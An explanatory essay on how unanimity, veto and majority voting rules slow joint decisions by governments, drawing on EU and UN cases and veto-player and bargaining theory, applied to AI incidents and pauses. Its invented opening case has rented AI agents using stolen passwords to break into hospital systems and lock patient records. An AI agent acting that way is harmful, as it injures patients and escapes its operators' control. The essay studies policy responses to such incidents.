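# Decision delay under unanimity and veto rules in cross-border responses, and what it means for AI incidents and pauses

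## Approval rules and the stages of a cross-border response

Decision delay is the time between a proposal for joint action and its adoption. It is a persistent problem in international organisations because governments answer to no common authority, and many of their joint decisions need the agreement of every member, or of every member in a privileged group. These rules protect each government from decisions it has refused, but reaching agreement takes time, and in an emergency the harm continues during negotiations. Governments have faced this problem in wars and in disputes over sanctions. It now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), since an AI system's developer, servers and users are often in different jurisdictions, meaning states or bodies such as the European Union (EU) that have their own legal power to act.

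### One incident, three countries

In an invented case, a company in Arland rents out AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and runs them in data centres in Belmark. On day 0, some of the agents start using stolen passwords to enter hospital computers in Corvia, and patient records become unreadable. Corvian engineers at first suspect ordinary criminals, but on day 3 they trace the break-ins to the agents, which completes the detection stage. On day 4, Corvia notifies the other two governments and hands over its logs.

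Under a standing agreement, the three countries can order a joint shutdown if all three consent. On day 5 Corvia proposes a shutdown in which Belmark's data centres would suspend the agents and Arland would stop the company from moving them elsewhere. Arland wants to run its own tests first. The ministers adopt the order on day 12, and the data centres switch off the last copies on day 14. On day 60, after the company has repaired the agents, the three governments lift the suspension.

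The harm lasted fourteen days, and decision delay accounts for seven of them, from day 5 to day 12. If the ministers had needed only one day, the data centres would have switched off the last copies on day 8. A different voting rule could not have shortened the five days before Corvia made its proposal, or the two days the data centres needed to carry out the order. If the countries had had no standing agreement, they might have had to write a treaty and then wait for ratification, in which each state confirms through its own procedures that the treaty binds it. Ratification can take far longer than the negotiation. So a slow response is weak evidence against a veto until somebody has worked out which stage took up the time.

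### How the rules count votes and abstentions

Under a unanimity rule, a decision passes only if no member votes against it or, in a stricter version, only if all members vote for it. The EU uses the milder version for matters its members consider sensitive, including foreign policy, the admission of new members and the EU's long-term budget, according to the Council of the EU's *Unanimity*. The Council is where ministers of the 27 member states vote. Under Article 238 of the EU's founding treaty, in the text published by the European Union (2016), abstentions do not block acts that require unanimity, so a government can let a decision through without endorsing it.

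Consensus means adoption without a vote when no member formally objects. The 57-state Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) defines it as "the absence of any objection" by a participating state. Consensus differs slightly from unanimity. According to the U.S. Helsinki Commission (2017), unanimity implies an affirmative vote, while consensus is more tacit. A delegation that dislikes a text but can accept it stays silent, since there is no vote to abstain from. The OSCE allows a narrow exception, "consensus minus one", for clear, gross and uncorrected violations of its commitments. Its members used this exception in July 1992 to suspend Yugoslavia.

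Under a silence procedure, a proposal is adopted by consensus unless someone objects by a deadline. The UN General Assembly turned to one in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped it from meeting. The United Nations' *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020) sets out the sequence. The Assembly's president sends the draft to all members with a deadline at least 72 hours away. If nobody objects, a second letter confirms adoption. If anyone does, the president announces that the silence is broken and may send the text back for consultations. A revised draft then needs a new round of at least 72 hours, so one objection raises the minimum from three days to six, plus the time spent on consultations. The instructions also noted that no vote was technically possible, so the majority could not outvote a member that kept objecting. The procedure does speed up decisions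 when no member objects strongly, because a government that fails to answer has consented.

A qualified majority is a required share of votes that is more than half but less than all. In the EU it takes 55% of member states, which is 15 of the 27, and those states must hold at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* adds that at least four states must oppose a proposal to block it, and that an abstention counts as a vote against. Under the EU's unanimity rule, abstentions don't block a proposal, so unanimity is harder to reach than a qualified majority only when a government is willing to vote against. If 14 governments vote for a proposal and 13 abstain, it passes under the unanimity rule but fails under the qualified majority rule.

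The UN Security Council combines a majority threshold with a veto, the power of one member to stop a decision alone. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent. Article 27 of the UN Charter, quoted in the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*, requires nine votes in favour on any matter. On matters other than procedure, the nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Since its first months, the Council has not counted a permanent member's abstention as a veto, although a literal reading of those words would make it one. *The Veto* (2015), by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, dates this practice to 29 April 1946, when the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Spain and the Council treated the resolution as adopted. The practice continued even though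 the Soviet delegate had said that the abstention should set no precedent.

Two votes in March 2026 show how the rule works. About two weeks into a war that began with Israeli and US airstrikes on Iran, the Council condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours by 13 votes to none. China and Russia disliked the text but abstained, so it passed. Russia then proposed its own draft, which received 4 votes in favour, 2 against and 9 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2817 (2026) Condemning Iran's 'Egregious Attacks' against Neighbours* (2026). The United States voted against that draft, but its vote was not a veto because four votes in favour were too few for the draft to pass anyway.

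### Late decisions, missing decisions and weaker ones

A veto can delay a decision, prevent it, or change its content. People tend to call all three effects "delay", but each requires different evidence.

The EU's asset freezes and travel bans on nearly 3,000 people and companies, part of its sanctions on Russia, were due to expire on 15 September 2026, and renewal needed unanimity. The member states' ambassadors failed to agree on 2 September and again on 9 September. Slovakia wanted to renew the sanctions for six months instead of the proposed year and to remove several names (Censor.NET, *European Union fails to extend sanctions against Russia for one year*, 2026). On 14 September the ambassadors extended the sanctions by seven days to allow more time for talks. By then, France had joined Slovakia in asking to remove the billionaire Alisher Usmanov, according to Reuters' *EU envoys extend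 Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal* (2026). Latvia strongly opposed removing him or a second businessman, Mikhail Fridman (The Brussels Times, *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs*, 2026). The ambassadors reached a deal on 22 September, after Latvia dropped its veto and abstained, according to *EU envoys back three-year extension of sanctions on Russia* (2026) by the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

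That was twenty days after the first failed attempt, but the delay did little damage because the short extension kept the sanctions in force throughout. The bargaining did change the content. The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years* (2026) reports that Usmanov and Fridman came off the list, while everyone else stayed on it until September 2029. Compared with the one-year renewal proposed at the start of the month, the final deal covered two fewer people but lasted much longer.

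Sometimes a veto prevents any decision. Between October 2011 and May 2014, China and Russia vetoed four Security Council draft resolutions on the war in Syria. Security Council Report puts the death toll at about 3,000 at the time of the first veto and about 150,000 at the fourth, which shows how much a crisis can worsen while a council is deadlocked. These figures do not measure how many lives the drafts would have saved, and the fourth draft would only have referred Syria to the International Criminal Court.

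Other drafts never reach a vote because their sponsors expect a permanent member to block them. Diplomats call this the "hidden" or "pocket" veto. In November 2014 Australia proposed a small unit in the UN secretariat to support work on sanctions. Russia objected, partly because it thought the unit could become a policymaking body that challenged the Council's authority. After painstaking talks and postponements of the vote, Australia never formally tabled the draft, which Security Council Report thought would most likely have been vetoed.

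The Council's response to the Gaza crisis of July and August 2014 was one of the weaker decisions. Members circulated three draft resolutions but voted on none of them, and the Council issued only one presidential statement and one statement to the press. The United States cast no veto, though Security Council Report judged that the US position limited what the Council could do. Some European members also held back because they wanted a ceasefire before a resolution, so the weak outcome was not due to one veto holder alone.

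This makes decision delay hard to measure. Average adoption time includes only adopted proposals, so a rule that blocks the most contested proposals can look fast. A text with little substance that passes in two days also looks like a fast decision.

### What happens when nobody agrees

How much a late or missing decision matters depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if there is no agreement by the deadline. The default is often the status quo, meaning the policy in force before the decision, so a blocked proposal changes nothing. (Theorists use the term "gridlock interval" for the range of existing policies that a voting rule makes impossible to change.) But some policies have an expiry date, and these lapse if there is no agreement to renew them.

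The UN mission in Western Sahara ended when the Security Council failed to renew its mandate. The Council had sent the mission in 1991 to monitor a ceasefire and prepare a referendum, and its mandate needed periodic renewal. On 30 October 2026, one day before the mandate ran out, the Council voted on two drafts. The American draft won 11 votes, but Russia vetoed it. The Russian draft got 3 votes in favour and 1 against, with 11 abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). Lederer's *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (2026) reported that the American draft would have extended the mission until 30 April 2027 and the Russian draft until 31 October 2027. Because neither passed, the mandate lapsed earlier than either side had proposed.

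The EU changed its rules on Russia's central bank assets so that they stay frozen unless governments agree to release them. It had frozen the assets in 2022 under rules that required all 27 governments to renew the freeze every six months, so any one of them could have ended it by refusing. On 12 December 2025 the Council moved the freeze to Article 122 of the EU treaty, a provision for economic emergencies that allows a qualified majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the move, as Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for legal scholars, noted. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) sets no renewal date for the freeze. The European Commission reviews it every year, and it is to end once Russia has stopped the war, has paid reparations and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. Ending it takes an amendment, which also needs a qualified majority, so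 no government can release the money alone.

Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, writes that dropping unanimity "undoubtedly accelerated" the decision. That is plausible, though Kreilinger doesn't compare times. The change of default will probably matter for longer than the days saved in December. Four governments, including Belgium, reportedly put on record that the manoeuvre should not become a precedent. The regulation also shows that part of the implementation can lag behind adoption. The ban on transfers took effect the day after publication, but banks and other holders had until 14 March 2026 to report which assets they held.

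Arland, Belmark and Corvia had the same choice when they wrote their shutdown order. If the suspension expires after 30 days unless all three renew it, Arland can end it alone. If it lasts until all three agree to lift it, Corvia can prolong it alone, even after the repaired agents have passed every test.

### What AI would ask of these rules

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. In a joint response, governments would have to share technical evidence quickly, suspend a particular system or cut off its access to servers, and agree on when it may run again, all within days and on incomplete information. An AI pause is an agreed halt or limit on the development of more capable AI systems. Governments would have to settle what the limit covers, hold their own companies to it for months or years, let others check that they are doing so, and decide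 together when to end it. If talks on an incident fail, the system keeps running wherever no government has stopped it on its own authority. If talks on starting a pause fail, development continues. Once a pause is in force, whether it lapses or continues without further agreement depends on whether it has an expiry date.

One proposed way to reduce the delay is to have fewer vetoes, either by moving decisions to a qualified majority or by persuading veto holders to restrain themselves. France and Mexico tried persuasion at the UN, and by October 2015, 80 states supported their declaration asking the permanent members not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. In the invented incident, a two-out-of-three rule would have let Corvia and Belmark outvote Arland on day 5, but Arland might still not have made its company comply.

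The case for keeping consent starts from that doubt. Powerful states may refuse to join an arrangement that can overrule them, or may ignore its decisions when it does. At the 1945 conference that founded the UN, the US senator Tom Connally told critics of the veto that if they defeated it, they would also have torn up the Charter, and he then ripped up a copy in front of them.

Others would keep the voting rule but allow action before agreement. An official, agency or affected state would have emergency powers to take a provisional measure, a temporary step before the full procedure is complete. Belmark could then have switched the agents off on day 5 and left the ministers to debate the decision afterwards, but if Corvia's engineers were wrong, it would have shut down a harmless system.

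## Veto-player theory: why more approvals make a joint decision harder

In the invented incident, Arland delayed the shutdown for seven days because it wanted to run its own tests first. Whether governments in that position can agree depends on what each wants and whose consent the rule requires. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a general theory of this problem in a 1995 article and a 2002 book. The theory centers on veto players, actors whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. A veto player may be one person, such as a president, or a body that votes, such as a parliament.

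Tsebelis designed the theory to compare countries. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) compares them by how many veto players they have, how far apart those players' positions are, and how united each player is internally. Scholars had previously mostly compared countries one feature at a time, such as whether they had a presidential or parliamentary system, or a two-party or multiparty one.

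The same questions apply to a council of governments. Under a unanimity rule, every government is a veto player. Under a qualified majority rule, usually no single government is a veto player, and the council as a whole counts as one. On the UN Security Council, only the five permanent members are veto players.

### Which policies can beat the status quo

In one of Tsebelis's examples, three legislators must set two budgets, one for defence and one for social security. Each legislator has an ideal point, the combination he or she likes best, and prefers combinations closer to it. A legislator therefore supports a proposal only if it is closer to his or her ideal point than the status quo is. The winset of the status quo is the set of proposals that would win enough support to replace it.

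If a policy's winset is empty, that policy cannot change. The core is the set of all policies with an empty winset. When members disagree along a single scale, such as the size of one budget, the core is called the gridlock interval.

A small winset permits only small changes, and the players may not bother with a slight improvement if changing a policy takes effort. Tsebelis therefore uses the size of the winset to measure what he calls policy stability, with a smaller winset meaning a more stable policy. He does not treat stability as good or bad in itself, since whether people want it depends on whether they like the status quo.

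*Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (Schulz and König, 2000) illustrates the gridlock interval with a council of seven members whose ideal points are the whole numbers from 1 to 7. For a cross-border danger, the scale could represent how much risk a policy leaves in place, so member 1 would want the strictest controls and member 7 the loosest.

Under unanimity, the council cannot change any status quo from 1 to 7, because tightening the policy makes things worse for member 7 and loosening it makes things worse for member 1. If five of the seven votes are enough, only policies from 3 to 5 are stuck. With the status quo at 6, members 1 to 5 all want something stricter and can outvote the other two. At 4, only three members want to tighten the policy and three want to loosen it, so neither side has five votes. Requiring five votes instead of seven shrinks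 the gridlock interval from six points wide to two.

### Number, distance and the member in the middle

Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it, because a proposal then has to satisfy the newcomer as well as everyone who already had a veto. If an eighth member joins the council at position 4, the gridlock interval under unanimity still runs from 1 to 7. Members 2 to 6 could give up their vetoes without making any policy easier to change, because any proposal that satisfies both member 1 and member 7 also satisfies everyone between them. A veto player whose position lies between those of the others therefore adds no obstacle, which Tsebelis calls the absorption rule.

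Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, proves the rule for any number of issues. A line halfway between a proposal and the status quo, at right angles to the path joining them, separates the positions closer to the proposal from those closer to the status quo. If all the existing veto players prefer the proposal, they are all on its side of the line. A newcomer positioned between them must be on that side too, and so will also prefer the proposal.

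In the invented incident, if Belmark's position was between Corvia's and Arland's, abolishing Belmark's veto would have made no difference. But a two-out-of-three rule would have made Belmark the most important country, because neither of the others could have won without it. The gridlock interval would have shrunk to a single point, Belmark's position.

In France, the president's signature adds no obstacle when the president and the parliamentary majority come from the same camp. Under President François Mitterrand, a hostile right-wing majority tried to legislate by ordinance, a type of government decree that the president has to sign. Mitterrand refused to sign, so the majority passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

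The number of required approvals is therefore a poor guide to how hard agreement will be. If 27 governments disagree along one scale, unanimity in effect leaves only two veto players, the governments at either extreme. But a government in the middle on one question can be at the extreme on another. If Belmark is moderate on the shutdown but extreme on who should compensate the data centres, its veto matters again when both questions are in the same package.

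Distance has a more predictable effect. If the gaps between the seven members all grow by half, the gridlock interval widens from six points to nine under unanimity, and from two points to three under the five-vote rule. The interval's width depends on the distance between the members whose votes decide the result. If only member 7 moves, to position 10, the gridlock interval under unanimity runs from 1 to 10, but under the five-vote rule it is still 3 to 5, because the council does not need member 7's vote. This is the main protection that a majority rule offers against one government with unusual views.

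That protection weakens when some members vote against everything, because a majority rule can then come close to requiring unanimity. Tsebelis gives the example of a parliament of six equal parties in which four must agree. If one party opposes every bill on principle, four of the other five must agree. In the council of seven, if member 1 rejects every proposal, any tightening needs the votes of members 2 to 6, and the gridlock interval under the five-vote rule grows from 3–5 to 3–6.

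### When an incident moves the status quo

An incident can change the status quo even when the written policy stays the same, because members learn that the policy leaves far more risk in place than they had thought. Suppose the status quo was at 4, where neither voting rule allowed any change, and an incident moves it to 9. Every member now wants stricter controls, so the council can act even under unanimity.

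Under unanimity, member 7, the member least troubled by the danger, limits how strict the controls can be. Its ideal point is two steps from the new status quo, so it will accept only outcomes less than two steps from that ideal point. Unanimity therefore allows only outcomes between 5 and 9. If five votes are enough, the council can ignore members 6 and 7, and the limit depends on member 5. Member 5's ideal point is four steps from the status quo, so the five-vote rule allows outcomes between 1 and 9. The table applies the same calculation to smaller shocks.

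| Status quo after the incident | Outcomes possible under unanimity | Outcomes possible with five votes of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | none |
| 6 | none | between 4 and 6 |
| 8 | between 6 and 8 | between 2 and 8 |
| 9 | between 5 and 9 | between 1 and 9 |

A severe shock can thus lead a council to act even though every member keeps its veto, but the response may still be weak. Under unanimity, member 7 would accept controls as strict as member 1 wants only if the status quo reached 13. A moderate incident that moves the status quo only to 6 produces no response under unanimity, even though five of the seven members want to act.

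The weak response may also be hard to strengthen later. Suppose the council agrees unanimously on 6. That policy becomes the status quo, and it lies inside the gridlock interval, so members 6 and 7 can each block anything stricter. Under the five-vote rule, members 1 to 5 could tighten the policy further. The five-vote rule also makes an excessive response easier to correct. If the council had gone down to 1 in alarm, members 3 to 7 could loosen the controls.

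When a policy has an expiry date, members compare a proposal with what happens if the policy lapses, rather than with the current policy. (Tsebelis remarks that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo" for this reason.) Suppose a policy at 4 is about to expire, and the risk would rise to 9 without it. Under unanimity, the council cannot renew the policy unchanged, because member 7 is three steps from 4 and only two from 9. That member prefers to let the policy lapse unless the others weaken it to something above 5. If five votes are enough, the council can renew the policy unchanged. Slovakia's bargaining over the EU's sanctions list in September 2026 fits this pattern.

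Tsebelis (2002) argues in *Veto Players* that judges and bureaucrats also become more independent when gridlock makes it hard for legislators to overrule them. If an agency with emergency powers set the policy anywhere from 1 to 7, a council that needed unanimity could not reverse it. A council that needed five votes could reverse anything below 3 or above 5.

### Who makes the proposal

The winset gives a range of possible outcomes. In the theory, which one the council chooses depends on who writes the proposal. Tsebelis uses the term agenda setter for a veto player who can present the others with a "take it or leave it" offer. A sensible agenda setter proposes the policy it likes best among those the others would accept.

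With the status quo at 9 and a unanimity rule, member 1 would propose a policy just above 5, the strictest that member 7 would accept. Member 7 would propose 7, which everyone else would accept because they prefer it to 9. Control of the agenda therefore shifts the outcome by about two points. Under the five-vote rule it shifts the outcome by about six, because members 1 and 7 could each get almost exactly what they want. This fits a general result in Tsebelis's book that the more stable the policy, the less it matters who controls the agenda. If the status quo is at 4, no proposal can pass, so it doesn't matter who writes one.

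Agenda control also qualifies the absorption rule. Member 6's veto adds nothing under unanimity, but if member 6 writes the proposal, the outcome is 6. A country whose consent hardly matters may still have great influence if it writes the draft.

In the EU, only the European Commission may formally propose laws, and the governments in the Council can amend its proposals only by unanimity. Schulz and König report that scholars agree the spread of qualified majority voting made the Commission considerably more powerful, as the theory predicts. In an emergency, the agenda setter might be whichever government first understood what was happening. But true take-it-or-leave-it offers are rare between governments. Arland could answer Corvia's draft with its own, and the theory could then give only the range of possible settlements.

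### Governments that disagree internally

Each of the seven council members has one fixed ideal point, but real governments often depend on a coalition or a parliament whose members want different things. Tsebelis finds that if such a body decides by simple majority, internal disagreement makes it more open to changing policy. Different majorities can form behind different proposals, so the body may accept a policy that a single decision-maker with views at its centre would reject.

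The geometry limits how far this goes. Let *d* be the distance from the body's centre to the status quo, and let *r* be the radius of the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the members into two halves. Anything a majority could accept lies within *d* + 2*r* of the centre. If *d* is 5 and *r* is 0.5, a single person at the centre would accept nothing more than 5 steps away, while the body might accept something up to 6 steps away. The yolk is usually small, so the extra distance is usually small too.

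Tsebelis uses this to explain why US President Clinton's ambitious health-care plan failed while small changes were later possible. In his diagram, the status quo lies inside the triangle formed by the president, the House and the Senate. If all three were individuals, they could not have agreed on any change. Because the House and Senate are large chambers, minor changes could still win a majority.

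When a body needs a qualified majority, internal disagreement has the opposite effect. The deciding votes then belong to members far from the centre, who are harder to satisfy when members' views are more widely spread. If Arland's government needed two thirds of parliament to agree before joining a shutdown, divisions in parliament would be an obstacle, whereas they might help slightly if it needed only a simple majority.

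A veto can also be hard to spot in the formal rules. Some scholars expected the United States to pass fewer important laws when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress, but Mayhew found no such difference. Tsebelis replies that a minority of 40 out of 100 senators can prevent a vote by prolonging debate (the filibuster), so even a party that controls the presidency and Congress usually needs some opposition votes. The reply is plausible, but it came after the finding, and a theory is hard to refute if its supporters can identify another veto player whenever a prediction fails.

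Other evidence is more favourable to the theory. Tsebelis's book compares laws on working time and working conditions in parliamentary democracies. Countries with one or few veto players passed significant laws more often than countries with many, particularly when the many veto players held widely differing positions. Yet countries with many veto players passed more laws overall, most of them minor. Judging a council by how many texts it adopts could therefore make one with many veto players look more decisive than one with few.

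According to veto-player theory, having many veto players with very different positions guarantees that policy will hardly change, but having few only makes change possible, because a government that can act alone may still prefer the status quo. Removing vetoes from an emergency procedure would therefore remove an obstacle without ensuring that anybody acts.

### From whether to how long

This model doesn't account for time. The members know each other's preferences and vote as if they would never meet again, and the policy either changes at once or stays the same. The model can therefore predict that a council will be unable to tighten a policy at 4, but not whether a council facing a status quo of 9 will need two days or two months to change it.

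Schulz and König wanted to explain how long the EU takes to pass laws, so they added the assumption that decisions are slower when the gridlock interval is wider, which they call a conjecture. They relied on a static model because few models that included time gave testable predictions.

Their reasoning starts from a case in which the simple model predicts no change. Suppose the council of seven needs five votes and the status quo is just above 3. Members 4 to 7 want looser controls, but they are one vote short, and member 3 is almost perfectly content. The four can still try to win member 3 over with a side payment, a concession on another law, or the promise of a future concession. Such deals can rescue a proposal, but they take time to negotiate. When five members already agree, the council needs no such deal and can decide quickly. A wider gridlock interval means that more proposals need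 such bargaining.

Schulz and König thought the assumption should be "relatively uncontroversial", and their own data fit it, with much longer delays under unanimity. But it depends on bargains in which a player accepts an unattractive policy in return for a promise on another issue, and Tsebelis deliberately excludes these in a footnote to his 2002 book. He doesn't deny that they happen, but he objects that including them would make almost any outcome possible and systematic analysis impossible. So the part of the argument about time comes from outside his theory. It also suggests a second way to interpret delay, since a long negotiation may produce a decision that would otherwise never have been made.

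It is also not entirely clear which feature of the model should determine speed. The incident that moved the status quo from 4 to 9 did not change the width of the gridlock interval, which depends only on the members and the voting rule. Read literally, the conjecture therefore implies that the incident would not make the council any faster. Under unanimity, however, the winset grew from nothing to a range of four points. If speed depends on the size of the winset, a severe shock should speed up decisions as well as make them possible.

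Drüner, Klüver and colleagues (2018), in *The core or the winset?*, compared the two measures using EU decisions. They found that the winset had a strong and systematic influence. When it was smaller, decisions took longer and policy could change less. This is encouraging for councils in an emergency, though evidence about EU lawmaking may not carry over to a crisis measured in days. The finding also weighs against the possibility that a large winset slows decisions by giving members more outcomes to argue about.

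On either measure, unanimity should be slower than a majority rule with the same members and status quo. Neither measure covers everything that affects speed. Bressanelli, Koop and Reh (*In the shadow of the European Council*, 2026) argue that EU laws move faster when national leaders declare them a priority at a summit. Corda (*The Politics of Sanctions Compliance*, 2022) suggests that governments under sanctions respond faster when fewer actors control the agenda. In both cases, speed could change even if the number of vetoes did not.

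### Unknown preferences

Applying the theory to a real council requires knowing where its members stand. Schulz and König assumed, rather than estimated, that governments wanted similar things in the EU's original policy areas, such as trade and agriculture, and differed more over subjects such as the environment. That is reasonable as an average, but it does not show which member will block a particular proposal.

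The gap has caused problems in later work that tries to measure whether the EU slowed down as new countries joined, or while Margaret Thatcher governed Britain. König (2008), in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*, objects that the conclusions remain speculative without estimates of what the governments wanted. Thatcher's years in office differ from later years in many ways, and a variable that only marks the period cannot separate the effects of those differences.

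One remedy is to ask people who followed the negotiations. For 66 contested EU proposals from 1999 to 2001, researchers asked experts to estimate each of the 15 member states' positions on 174 disputed issues and how much each state cared about each issue. This takes a lot of work even after the event, and an emergency leaves no time for it. Governments also have reasons to misstate their positions while they are bargaining.

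Findings about veto players can depend on how researchers define and measure them. Corda repeated a statistical study of how domestic veto players affect a country's response to sanctions, but defined and measured them differently, and the relationship reversed direction. Corda warns that the dataset has limits, so the new result is not clearly better than the old one.

Even if members' preferences are unknown, one can still count the combinations of members that could pass a decision. Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs*, did this for an EU of 25 states, which could form about 33.6 million coalitions. Under the voting rules of the 2001 Treaty of Nice, 3.6% of these coalitions were large enough to adopt a proposal, compared with 10.1% under the qualified majority rule that the EU now uses. Under unanimity with no abstentions, only the coalition of all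 25 states could adopt one.

These numbers measure how demanding each rule is, not its chance of success. Tsebelis points out that winning coalitions could be a tiny share of all possible coalitions and still form very often, if the same countries tend to want the same things. For example, unanimity among 25 governments allows only one winning coalition, but it will form easily if they all fear the same danger.

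### Vetoes that nobody uses

The EU's record seems to fit the theory poorly. Agreement should have become harder as membership grew from 12 to 27, but König and Junge (2009), in *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, report that over several decades more than 90% of the Commission's proposals were eventually adopted, and that governments seldom voted against them. Models based on the governments' positions had predicted far more vetoes than occurred.

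Some scholars credit a habit of consensus for agreements reached despite vetoes. According to *Taming of the shrews* (2025), members of the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet, expect one another not to exaggerate their demands or exploit their vetoes. A leader who helps the others today can count on their help later, a norm political scientists call diffuse reciprocity.

König and Junge prefer a strategic explanation. In their study of 48 proposals, models that treated each proposal separately could barely explain the consensus. Models that allowed for logrolling, in which governments trade support on one proposal for support on another, explained it much better. The trades worked between proposals in the same policy area and between proposals negotiated at the same time.

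The EU's ministers are always negotiating many laws, so a government that loses on one can gain on another. If Arland, Belmark and Corvia set up an emergency body that met only to decide on shutdowns, they would have little to trade, and a disagreement that the EU would settle with a package deal might end in a veto. Governments that rarely meet would also have a weaker habit of helping one another.

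The EU may also have its own version of the Security Council's hidden veto. Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote?* describes a premise common to many fields of political science, that actors adjust their behaviour to the possibility of a vote, whether or not one takes place. König and Junge find that the Commission tries to propose changes that all governments want to make in the same direction, so that they disagree only about the size. The Commission's high success rate is therefore partly a result of avoiding proposals that some governments would oppose.

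## Why states hold out, and the case for majority voting

Veto-player theory can show that agreement in a council is possible, yet governments that would all gain from an agreement often take weeks to reach one. They spend some of that time arguing over who carries the burden and some getting the text approved at home. Majority voting can shorten both, but a government may then be bound by a decision it opposed.

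### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described this trade-off in their 1962 chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, online at Econlib. They considered how many people a sensible person would want to have to agree to a collective decision. External costs are the losses that person expects from other people's decisions. These costs fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and they reach zero at unanimity, because nobody willingly approves a decision that harms them. Decision costs are the time and effort of bargaining, which rise with the number of people who must agree. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

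Unanimity would be the best rule if there were no decision costs. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, acknowledges that dictatorship would be the best rule if those costs were all that mattered.

Bargaining does more harm in an emergency because the damage continues while governments talk, which favours a rule that requires fewer approvals. But being outvoted can also do a state more harm in an emergency. Arland would lose far more from an unwanted shutdown of a major company than from an unwanted reporting form. So the urgency of an incident does not settle which rule is better.

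Unanimity reduces external costs to zero only in the sense that no decision can be imposed on Corvia without its consent. The agents can still harm its hospitals while the ministers argue. Buchanan and Tullock allow for this in *The Rule of Unanimity*, where they treat a failure to act together as a failure to remove an external cost.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

After the First World War, the main parties in France, Germany and Italy agreed that their governments had to cut large budget deficits, but disagreed about who should pay. The right favoured indirect taxes and proportional income taxes, while the left wanted levies on capital and more progressive income taxes. Inflation continued in the meantime. Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, explain such delays as a war of attrition, a model biologists first used for two animals fighting over a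 prize. Fighting hurts both, but each carries on because the other may give up first.

The model explains why a plan can fail and then pass almost unchanged. Raymond Poincaré stabilised France's finances in 1926 with a programme that closely resembled his unsuccessful one of 1924. In a war of attrition, two more years of losses can make one side accept terms it had refused.

Each side compares what it would lose by waiting a little longer with its expected gain, which is the chance that the rival concedes in that time multiplied by the value of the concession. In the simplest case, two states each lose *c* per day of delay, and each gains *v* if the other concedes. Both are willing to keep waiting only if the rival's daily chance of conceding is *c*/*v*. Since either may concede, the chance that the standoff ends on a given day is about 2*c*/*v*, and the expected delay is *v*/(2*c*) days.

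Suppose Arland and Corvia disagree about who will pay for the repairs. If *v* is 20 and *c* is 1, each has a 5% chance of conceding on any day, and the expected delay is 10 days. About one standoff in twenty would last more than 30 days. If waiting costs ten times as much, the expected delay falls to one day.

In this model, states decide faster when an incident is more severe, but the total damage does not fall. If two states each lose 1 a day for ten days, they lose 20 in total, the same as if each loses 10 in a single day. On average, their combined loss equals the value of the prize, however fast they decide.

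Reducing *v* helps more, because it reduces both the delay and the damage. Alesina and Drazen find that there is no delay if the two sides share the burden equally, and that delay grows as the split becomes more unequal. If three countries had agreed in advance how to divide the cost of a shutdown, they would have one less thing to negotiate.

Measures that make waiting more comfortable prolong delay. Alesina and Drazen expect countries that protect people from inflation, for example by linking wages to prices, to delay reform longer. The EU's seven-day extension of its Russia sanctions may have had a similar effect, since it spared every government the consequences of missing the deadline.

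Some evidence from national politics supports the model. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, studied a large sample of countries and found that governments were more likely to stabilise their finances during a crisis and when the executive faced fewer constraints. But parties within a country share a treasury and a police force, unlike governments on an international council.

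### When the holdout bears little of the cost

A holdout is a member that withholds agreement to get a better deal. Its position is strongest when most of the harm falls on others. If the two states' daily losses differ, the expected delay is *v* divided by the sum of those losses. If *v* is still 20 and Corvia still loses 1 a day, but Arland loses only 0.1, the expected delay rises from 10 days to about 18.

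In this version of the model, each state's chance of conceding depends on the *other* state's cost, because the prospect of a concession is what keeps the other state willing to wait. Corvia would therefore have only a 0.5% chance of conceding each day, and Arland a 5% chance. It is hard to believe that Arland, which hardly suffers, would usually give in first.

In a more realistic version, each state knows its own waiting cost but has to guess the other's. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, works through a case where these costs lie between 1 and 2. If the states value next year's benefits 10% less than this year's, a state with a cost of 2 concedes at once. Unless its rival conceded first, a state with a cost of 1.5 would hold out for about four years, and one with a cost of 1.1 for about seventeen. A state shows that its waiting cost is low by holding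 out, which is why merely claiming to be patient would not convince anyone.

Alesina and Drazen find that if everyone knows which side delay hurts most, that side concedes immediately because it has no hope of outlasting the others. If Corvia's hospitals were visibly failing and Arland was plainly unaffected, the countries might reach a deal within hours, on Arland's terms. A quick decision under unanimity can therefore be a sign that one member had no choice but to concede.

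### Long agreements and severe shocks

Political scientists had often argued that governments cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Fearon agrees that this makes an agreement easier to enforce, but shows that it also makes the agreement harder to reach. The longer the terms will last, the more a state gains by holding out for better ones. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10% a year, so the expected delay is at most one year. At 5% a year, the same formula would give a maximum of two years.

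Governments should therefore find it easier to agree on a 30-day suspension than on permanent rules. They should also negotiate more seriously when they can monitor compliance. If nobody expects the terms to hold, a government loses little by blocking forever or by signing at once with no intention of complying.

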